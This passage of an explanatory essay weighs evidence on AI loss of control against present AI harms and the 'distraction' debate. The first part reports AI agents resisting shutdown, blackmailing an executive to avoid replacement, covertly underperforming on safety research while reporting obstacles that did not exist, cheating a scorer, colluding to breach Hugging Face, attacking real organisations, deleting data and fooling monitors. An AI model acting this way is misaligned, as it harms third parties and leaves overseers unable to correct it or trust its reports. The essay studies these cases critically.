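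Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the model had received conflicting instructions, one to finish the problems and one to allow the shutdown. When they made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. Palisade then tried other wordings on more models. Clearer instructions generally reduced the sabotage but did not always end it, and in one set-up a model sabotaged the shutdown in 97% of runs. Most likely, these models were pursuing the task and the shutdown would have stopped them from finishing. Omohundro predicted similar behaviour, but the danger is less alarming than the headline rates suggest, because a clear instruction usually removes it.

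The same year, Anthropic ran an experiment that gave 16 models, including some from its competitors, control of email at a fictional company. A model could learn from the messages that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

Anthropic had arranged the scenario so that blackmail was almost the only way for the model to avoid replacement. The company acknowledged that the scenario was artificial and said it knew of no such case in real use. In 2025, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, criticised the whole field, comparing it with 1970s research on whether apes could learn language. That research relied too much on striking anecdotes and used too few control conditions.

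Artificial settings can also make a model look safer than it is. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 55% of runs where it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of runs where it wrote that it was in a test.

While using GPT-6 Astra for safety research, OpenAI researchers noticed that it was abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. They then gave it matched programming tasks, described either as safety research or as capabilities research. In the 2026 results, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, it met about 10% of the hidden requirements when the task was described as safety research and 16% when it was described as capabilities research.

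OpenAI's Marcus Williams said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thinks a simpler explanation is that the model treats such tasks as suspicious but doesn't openly refuse them. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half, which fits that explanation. The underperformance still matters for the fourth premise, because developers rely on AI to help with safety research, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misaligned.

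### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, with weaker safeguards than it uses for its public products. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an improvised board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

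*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days' work at OpenAI by outside investigators the company had invited. Within hours, the agents had found a general way to cheat on the test, but they wrongly expected the automatic scorer to reject it. Greenblatt (2026) writes that their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. The version of the scorer OpenAI was using did not make the check they were worried about, so days of hacking did not improve their scores.

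OpenAI attributes the incident to four patterns: cheating to earn rewards, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents taking on one another's goals. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that training had reinforced some of the behaviour. In one training exercise, an agent that had to recreate a software package got hold of the original, copied it and received a high reward. This was an ordinary programming task, so the problem also arose in agents that hadn't been told to hack.

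The findings on resistance to correction are mixed. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and passwords for the group, the kind of behaviour Omohundro predicted. But the agents showed little sign of trying to survive. They recruited "sacrificial" agents to end their own runs so that the others could learn about the scorer. Greenblatt reports that they tried to disguise their cheating but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

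OpenAI's response was slow. One team had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant these signs were. Staff rebuilt the affected system, which erased the board, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had made a new board. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the agents, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. Richards and colleagues expect warning signs to give people time to act. In this case the signs appeared about seven weeks before the breach, but the people who needed to act didn't recognise them. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it was able to stop the runs.

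The outside investigation was narrow. Nearly all its data came from 7 to 13 July, and its terms excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes. METR has since called for investigations into root causes, such as whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. METR says these could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

### Anthropic's incidents and the British tests

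On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests, and it later found a fourth incident, from January. In each case, the instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic describes what followed:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had a similar name to its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
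- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed.
- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts but stopped when it recognised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after failing to abort its task.

Anthropic first called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models treated the internet as part of a simulation in their written reasoning. After more analysis, it withdrew that account and concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points midway through the incident and added signs that its surroundings were real, it acknowledged the possible harm more often but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was much less likely to continue once there were clues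 that nobody had authorised the attack.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took the harmful action only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the figures to real situations. Anthropic's monitors for reckless reasoning would also have missed the original incident, because they too accepted Mythos 5's written claim that it was in a simulation.

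The four incidents involved seven runs, and Anthropic found nothing else as serious in a search of about 481 million transcripts. Most of those runs gave the model no comparable opportunity, so seven in 481 million understates how often it fails when it has one. Anthropic found no sign that the model pursued goals beyond its assigned task or tried to evade oversight. The company relied on Claude for part of the search, and METR has agreed to investigate independently.

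AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July 2026. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and the developers' cyber filters were switched off. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people to try to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no real-world harm from the actions, but it noted that several had failed only because people were vigilant.

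The set-up contributed to this behaviour. According to OpenAI, the agents were told which networks they could attack, but not how they could use the internet. Errors made some tasks appear impossible to solve within the rules. But AISI found that some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI hasn't established when the agents recognised that their actions were real.

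### Later reports

More cases became public in the autumn. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki, and that the company admitted it had not disclosed the episode. Another OpenAI agent bypassed controls on an Australian Medicare statistics site and opened non-public files, but no patient records were found, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026). On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them.

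California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state's attorney general alleges 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI denies neglecting safety and says all large developers face such risks. No court has yet tested the allegations.

In December Perplexity, an AI search company, blocked an autonomous AI agent that was seeking its cloud credentials, and related attacks obtained credentials from two other companies, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026). An attack like this is misuse if criminals set the agent to work, and loss of control only if the agent's operator didn't intend it.

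Some suspected rogue AI incidents turned out to have ordinary technical causes. When failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and American air traffic systems in November, the US homeland security secretary suggested that superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigators traced the failures to a network-capacity problem, a software bug and a router installation.

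Incident counts vary too much to show a reliable trend. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recorded 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, or about 340 in total. The security company Manifold lists only 59 between July 2025 and September 2026, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. The two organisations must be counting very different things. Manifold also found that companies took a median of 70 days to disclose an incident, and that fewer than a quarter of disclosures fully explained the cause.

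### Early warning or ordinary security failure

Many security specialists see familiar mistakes in these incidents. Willison, a software developer, found it "entirely unsurprising" that AISI's agents, with open internet access and no filters, attacked real targets. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises the warnings that OpenAI missed. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". If this reading is right, the remedies are mostly known: isolating the tests, watching them as they run, and checking that the tasks are solvable.

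The companies add that their public products have protections that these tests lacked. OpenAI claims in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that its production guardrails would have flagged the July activity as unsafe, and Anthropic says that one of its current filters would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Both claims are the companies' own assessments. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI's first round of repairs was insufficient.

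Poor security let the agents reach other companies' computers, but it doesn't explain why they attacked them. An ordinary program with accidental internet access would have done nothing with it. The agents kept looking for a way to complete the task, and some continued after noting in their reasoning that an attack was probably unauthorised. Better isolation would have prevented the damage without changing that behaviour.

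OpenAI calls the July breach a "warning shot". The computer scientist Stuart Russell says that "significant loss of control" is already happening. He is right if loss of control includes agents acting for weeks without their operators' knowledge. By the stricter definition, in which nobody can reliably stop or correct the system, the breach was at most a brief and partial case, because the agents had no defence once OpenAI knew about them.

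The incidents therefore strengthen the first two premises a great deal. They also weaken the assumption that developers will notice early signs and act on them. They provide much less support for the idea that agents will hide from their operators or resist shutdown for long, and none for the prediction of a permanent catastrophe. Predicting that outcome from the situation in July 2026 requires assuming that capability will grow faster than security and that agents will pursue aims that outlast a single task. It is plausible that capability will grow faster than security, but there is little direct evidence yet that agents will pursue such aims.

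In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one in July, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a persistent *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Because he wrote "could", he wouldn't be proved wrong if no such takeover happened in that time. But an agent that kept running on other people's machines after its developers had tried to stop it would be the first direct evidence for the part of the argument that is still inferred.

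## Evidence for present harms: audits, inquiries, court cases and incident databases

Unlike people who forecast loss of control, people who investigate past harms can question officials under oath, read internal memos, rerun an algorithm on old records and count the people affected. Some of the best evidence comes from public inquiries into welfare agencies, including one into a scheme that didn't use AI in the modern sense.

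### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government tried to recover overpaid welfare benefits through a largely automated scheme known as Robodebt. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by a financial regulator, explains that the scheme covered payments as far back as 2010–11 and relied heavily on *income averaging*. The department spread a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights, but the size of a benefit depended on what the person earned in each fortnight.

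Suppose a student claims benefits for 13 fortnights while earning nothing, then works for the other 13 at A$2,000 a fortnight. Averaging spreads these earnings across the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, the calculation produces an overpayment of A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, or A$6,500 in total, even though the student owes nothing. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, whose author prepared an expert report for the later inquiry, points out that students were especially likely to have uneven incomes because the academic and tax years don't coincide.

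The government raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, according to *Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for an inquiry. The government pursued about 381,000 of these people for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. The scheme had drawn heavy criticism by the end of 2016, but ministers kept it going for another three years.

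The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. Catherine Holmes, who led it, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. In her preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she writes that she had expected to learn how such an unreliable method became policy, but the many other failures startled her.

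In June 2026 the Federal Court approved A$475 million in compensation, on top of about A$112 million paid out in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 registered claimants will share the new sum, an average of A$3,800 each, according to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. The Nightly's *Robodebt scandal* reports that the government has lost well over A$2 billion on robodebt, including the debts it has forgiven.

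Commentators often list Robodebt among the harms of AI, but it used no learned system. It estimated people's fortnightly income by dividing their annual income by 26. It wouldn't count as AI under the European Union's AI Act, whose preamble excludes systems that merely carry out rules written by people. Robodebt is therefore not evidence that machine learning is dangerous, but it is very good evidence of what can happen when an institution automates decisions about people who can't easily challenge them. A law that covered only learned systems would not have applied to it.

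Formal verification wouldn't have helped either, because the fault was in the specification. Even if the software had averaged every income correctly, the debts would still have been unlawful.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

A learned system played a part in the Dutch scandal, though officials did much of the damage without it. From 2012 the tax authority treated parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a document incorrectly or paid too little of their own contribution, according to NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020). It also regarded dual nationality as suspicious. According to Herstel Toeslagen, the official site for affected parents, when the authority investigated a childcare organisation, it stopped paying benefits to every parent registered there before checking whether any of them had done anything wrong,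 and then lost or mishandled the papers they sent in.

From 2013 the tax authority also used a risk model, trained on earlier applications, to select new ones to check. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and related violations. But the mass stoppages didn't depend on the model, so the model can have caused only some of the harm.

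A Dutch parliamentary committee concluded in 2020 that the basic principles of the rule of law had been breached, and the government resigned over the committee's report, according to the House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service*. The number of victims is less certain. DutchNews (2021) reported at least 10,000 people, each due at least €30,000, while a later DutchNews headline gives over 33,000 acknowledged families.

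In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the parents who received compensation were not victims. It relied on internal emails and memos and on conversations with seven people close to the matter, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). If NRC is right, the ministry paid at least €600 million by mistake. If all 20,000 are among the 33,000 families, the true number of victims is nearer 13,000. After years of delay, the government had decided to pay quickly and generously, which was humane but made the payments a poor way to count victims.

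### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Unlike the Australian and Dutch victims, patients whom hospital software passes over for extra care usually never find out. American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that provide dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year.

In 2019 Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a widely used one. Auditors usually have to work from outside, but this team had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the quantity it was trained to predict, along with health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. They traced the bias as follows:

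1. The programme was meant for patients with the greatest health needs. Need is hard to measure, so the developer trained the algorithm to predict medical costs instead.
2. It predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 a year and white patients $34,059.
3. But Black patients cost less when they were equally ill, by an average of $1,801 a year for the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers suggest barriers to getting care, lower trust in doctors and discrimination as possible reasons.
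4. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that led to automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8.

The algorithm didn't use race as an input, so removing race could not have fixed it. The researchers trained three new versions that differed only in what they predicted, and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores in each.

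| What the algorithm predicts | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected, to 26.7%, and was only somewhat worse at identifying patients with high costs. The study is better known for its estimate that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. That estimate came from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black patients until those at the threshold were equally ill. The simulation used information about how ill patients actually were, which no algorithm has in advance,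 so 26.7% is a better guide to what retraining can achieve.

Doctors made the final choice for most patients, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, and the share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Human review may therefore be a weak safeguard.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers changed the prediction target to a mixture of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues did not estimate how many patients became sicker or died because the algorithm passed them over, so the audit shows that the selection was unfair and why, but does not establish the damage to health.

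### Face searches and job applications

Police use facial recognition software to compare a suspect's picture with large collections of licence or custody photographs. If the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons, a search of 10 million photographs will produce about ten false matches. If the culprit isn't in the collection, every match is false. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms. In one-to-one comparisons, many of them produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Black and Asian faces as for white ones. Some of the most accurate algorithms for searching databases showed no measurable difference, so the gap isn't inevitable.

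In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home for a watch theft he had not committed, and held him for 30 hours. A face search had matched a blurred image from a shop camera to his old driving-licence photograph. Detectives then put his picture in a line-up, and a security contractor who had seen only the video picked him out. This identification did not independently confirm the match, because the software selects faces that resemble the suspect's, and a witness is likely to notice the same resemblance.

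Detroit paid Williams $300,000 in 2024 and agreed that officers would no longer make arrests based on a face search alone. By January 2025 The Washington Post had found at least eight wrongful arrests after face searches in the United States. That is a small number, but there are probably others, because police don't always tell defendants that they were identified using software.

The best audits of hiring are experiments. In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington took more than 500 real CVs and added names typical of Black or white men and women. Three language models then ranked the CVs against job descriptions. The models favoured the white names in 85% of the tests and the women's names in 11%. No applicant lost a job in this experiment, and employers may use different models or add their own corrections.

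It is also unclear how much worse this is than ordinary recruitment. The economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large American companies and found that a typically Black name lowered the chance of a reply by about two percentage points. Replacing a biased model with a biased recruiter would not help applicants. But many employers may use the same model, so a single fault could shut an applicant out of all of them.

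Derek Mobley alleges something similar in a lawsuit against Workday, an American maker of recruitment software. He says its screening tools discriminated against him when he applied for more than 100 jobs. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed the age-discrimination claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants over 40. The judge did not rule on whether the software discriminates, which Workday denies.

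### Deepfakes and chatbots

Courts can reach firm conclusions about sexual *deepfakes*, which are realistic fabricated images of real people. In September 2025 Australia's Federal Court ordered Anthony Rotondo to pay A$343,500 for posting fake pornographic images of well-known women. The court had the images, knew who had posted them and could identify the victims.

The total number of such images is much less certain. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that the chatbot Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. Its researchers examined 20,000 of some 4.6 million images and scaled up the results. The figure for children is therefore based on about 100 images, which gives a margin of error of roughly 20% either way, not counting doubts about how the researchers judged age or sexualised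 content. British and European regulators opened investigations that month, but these are not findings against the company.

Claims that chatbots have contributed to suicides are harder to resolve. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company that offers chatbots with invented personalities, after her 14-year-old son, who had talked with one for months, died by suicide. A judge let most of her claims proceed in May 2025, and in January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle this case and several others. Garcia's case never went to trial, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused her son's death.

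The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but no one intervened. OpenAI replied in November that he had misused the product and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The parents' allegations and OpenAI's reply could both be true, since the record of conversations is long.

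These records are unusually good evidence of what a chatbot wrote, but weaker evidence of what would have happened without it. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, or about 1.2 million people at the time. Among so many people at risk, some will die whatever the chatbot writes, and a good answer may save others. A count of deaths among users therefore can't measure the chatbot's net effect, even if the evidence in a particular case is damning.

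Other evidence about companion chatbots has a similar gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a study of over 35,000 conversation excerpts that users of the companion app Replika had shared in an online community. The researchers found six kinds of harm, including verbal abuse and self-inflicted harm. But users chose which conversations to share, so the study can't establish how common these harms are. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's maker €5 million for its handling of personal data and its lack of age checks, not for psychological damage.

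### Young workers

When a worker never gets an interview, there is no transcript to examine, so evidence about jobs has to come from statistics. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over, then tracked employment from November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, to June 2026.

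Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed group is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. This gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and employment across the whole sample grew by about 6%. The change came mainly from companies hiring fewer young people, and it was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to assist them.

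Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused this. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the effect is larger in their sample than in national surveys. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release, and he suspects remote work. OPB adds that a New York Fed analysis also pointed to remote work and found that AI did not explain the rise in unemployment among young workers. But the gap in the payroll records remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for remote work, and it kept widening through mid-2026.

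Studies that find no effect often measure something different. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* presents a Yale Budget Lab study that found the mix of occupations across the whole economy stable over 33 months. This doesn't contradict the Stanford result, because workers under 26 are a small part of the economy and the Stanford team also found no widespread job losses. According to Datamation's *AI Hasn't Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025), the mix was changing slightly faster than in the past, but the change began before AI was widely used.

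The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* objects more directly that unemployment has risen among young people without degrees as well as among graduates, although those without degrees are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. This is good evidence that something other than AI has weakened the job market for young people, but AI could still have made it worse for some of them. Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment* adds that graduates' prospects had been worsening for years, and that only 3.7% of firms reported using AI in September 2023. Such low use makes AI an unlikely cause of the early decline, but AI could more plausibly have caused the later decline.

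Other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in occupations exposed to AI in the United States and Britain, according to SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute. AI has probably reduced junior hiring in some occupations, but nobody has reliably estimated how many jobs this involves. Even a good estimate would not show how much harm the reduction did, since some of the young people who missed out on those jobs will have found other work.

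### Incident databases

Two databases come closest to an overall count of harms from AI. Volunteers, researchers and journalists send reports to the AI Incident Database, and editors check whether an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. The database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, up from 233 in 2024 and fewer than 100 a year before 2022. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects incidents automatically from news in many languages. Its monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326.

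The OECD's count for one month was higher than the other database's count for a year. The two use different thresholds and sources, and neither is a random sample of incidents. Editors at the AI Incident Database rely heavily on English-language media and prominent cases. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that past totals also change as people add older incidents.

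Recorded incidents rose by about 55%, from 233 to 362. If 1,000 incidents had occurred in each year and the share that reached the database had grown from 23% to 36%, the count would have risen by about the same amount with no increase in harm. Journalists do write more about AI than they did in 2022. In a business survey by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. But among those affected, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. This suggests some real increase, though the companies reported their own incidents.

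For at least one kind of harm, the growth is so large that reporting alone probably doesn't explain it. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse imagery, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. Video generators became much better and easier to get in that time.

Incident counts also lack a denominator. Researchers can divide Waymo's crashes by the miles its cars drive, but nobody publishes the number of decisions, images and conversations that AI systems produce. If use tripled while incidents rose by 55%, more people were hurt but each use of AI became safer on average.

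An entry also contains little information about the scale of the harm. *AI Index Report 2026* gives three examples: antisemitic posts by Grok, romance scams with fabricated videos of the Chinese actor Jin Dong, and fake websites that imitated a bankrupt fabric shop. Each counts as one incident, as would a scandal with hundreds of thousands of victims. The same total can include both a fabricated photograph and an AI agent's break-in to a company's systems. The biased health-care algorithm might never have appeared in a database, because no patient knew to complain.

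Most of these records cover what happened but not what would have happened without AI, and a better database would not fix that. Measuring the harm that AI adds requires both, because scammers cloned websites before language models existed and recruiters discriminated without software.

People could fix the causes without knowing that difference. Australia cancelled the debts, Detroit changed its rules on arrests, and the health-care developer began work on a different prediction target. Each could act because investigators had identified specific victims and a specific fault. A government dividing a budget between present harms like these and loss of control would also need to estimate the total present harm, and this evidence doesn't support a reliable estimate.

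## Does concern about catastrophe take attention from present harms?

Some critics make the *distraction argument*, which holds that attention to projected catastrophes takes attention and resources from present harms. They think the public and governments already give too much weight to loss of control and too little to the people AI is harming now. The argument predates the open letters of 2023. Some experts whose 2022 interviews appear in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought that stories about superintelligence might distract people from more pressing issues.

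Whether talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms is an empirical question, separate from the moral question of which should come first. Richards and colleagues suggest that it could, because people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it. A trade-off is not certain, though, since the attention given to catastrophe might come from matters unrelated to AI, or a frightening story about AI might make people more curious about its other faults. The answer could also differ between newspaper readers, foundations and parliaments.

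### What individuals worry about

The best evidence is about individuals. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

One group of participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of The New York Times, so that the texts would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how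 large their impact would be.

The table shows the effect of the existential headlines. The adjusted P-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Scale | Study | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | 1 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
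| | 1–5 | 3 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | 1 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 1–5 | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If the headlines had distracted people, the seven effects on concern about immediate harms should be negative. Six are positive, though most are too small to distinguish from zero. The exception, in Study 2, counts against the claim in the paper's title. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. It didn't recur in the larger Study 3, whose figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4. A large drop in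 concern therefore looks unlikely, but a small one remains possible.

The design also has limits that more participants wouldn't fix. People read five headlines once and answered straight away, so the experiments can't detect any effect of years of coverage. The control group had also lived through the publicity of 2023. Most importantly, people rated each risk separately and could give all of them high scores, whereas front-page space and parliamentary sitting days are limited. In an announcement from the University of Zurich, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". A forum post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, goes further and treats the experiments as a complete refutation of the distraction argument. That is too strong, because the experiments didn't measure political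 agendas, funding or regulators' attention.

Polls cover a longer period, although they can't isolate the effect of any one message. If worry about catastrophe displaced other worries, we might expect the others to fall as it rose. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of American liberals are now concerned about AI ending humanity, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives has barely changed (from 45% to 44%). Worry about jobs has grown too. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) describes a March 2026 poll in which 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up 14 points from a year earlier.

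General unease about AI jumped earlier. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed within two points of that since. The jump coincided with the extinction warnings, but also with the arrival of ChatGPT.

By September 2026, after the summer's news about rogue agents, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). When asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same order. These questions compare misuse with autonomy, which doesn't quite match the distinction between present and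 projected harms, since someone who fears an AI-designed virus, a projected harm, would also choose misuse.

Other surveys compare the two kinds of harm more directly:

- In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 84% of Americans were concerned about misinformation and 83% about privacy, but only 41% that a technology would end the human race. The questions were about technology in general.
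- Travis M., in *What’s scaring people about AI?*, asked about 16 concerns. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control came top.
- In a survey by Anthropic, 64% of Americans worried about losing jobs to AI, 56% about losing the ability to think for themselves and 52% about misinformation, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent*.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy groups and a campaign agency, draw a practical lesson from such results. They argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, extinction does not compete well for the public's attention. The most thoroughly tested version of the distraction claim is that talk of extinction makes ordinary people care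 less about present harms, and it is probably false.

### Media coverage

Hardly anyone has directly tested whether concern about catastrophe takes media attention from present harms. Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, write that English-language media amplified the story of catastrophic risk throughout 2023. That story clearly got a lot of coverage, but to show distraction, a researcher would also have to count articles about present harms and estimate how many there would have been without it.

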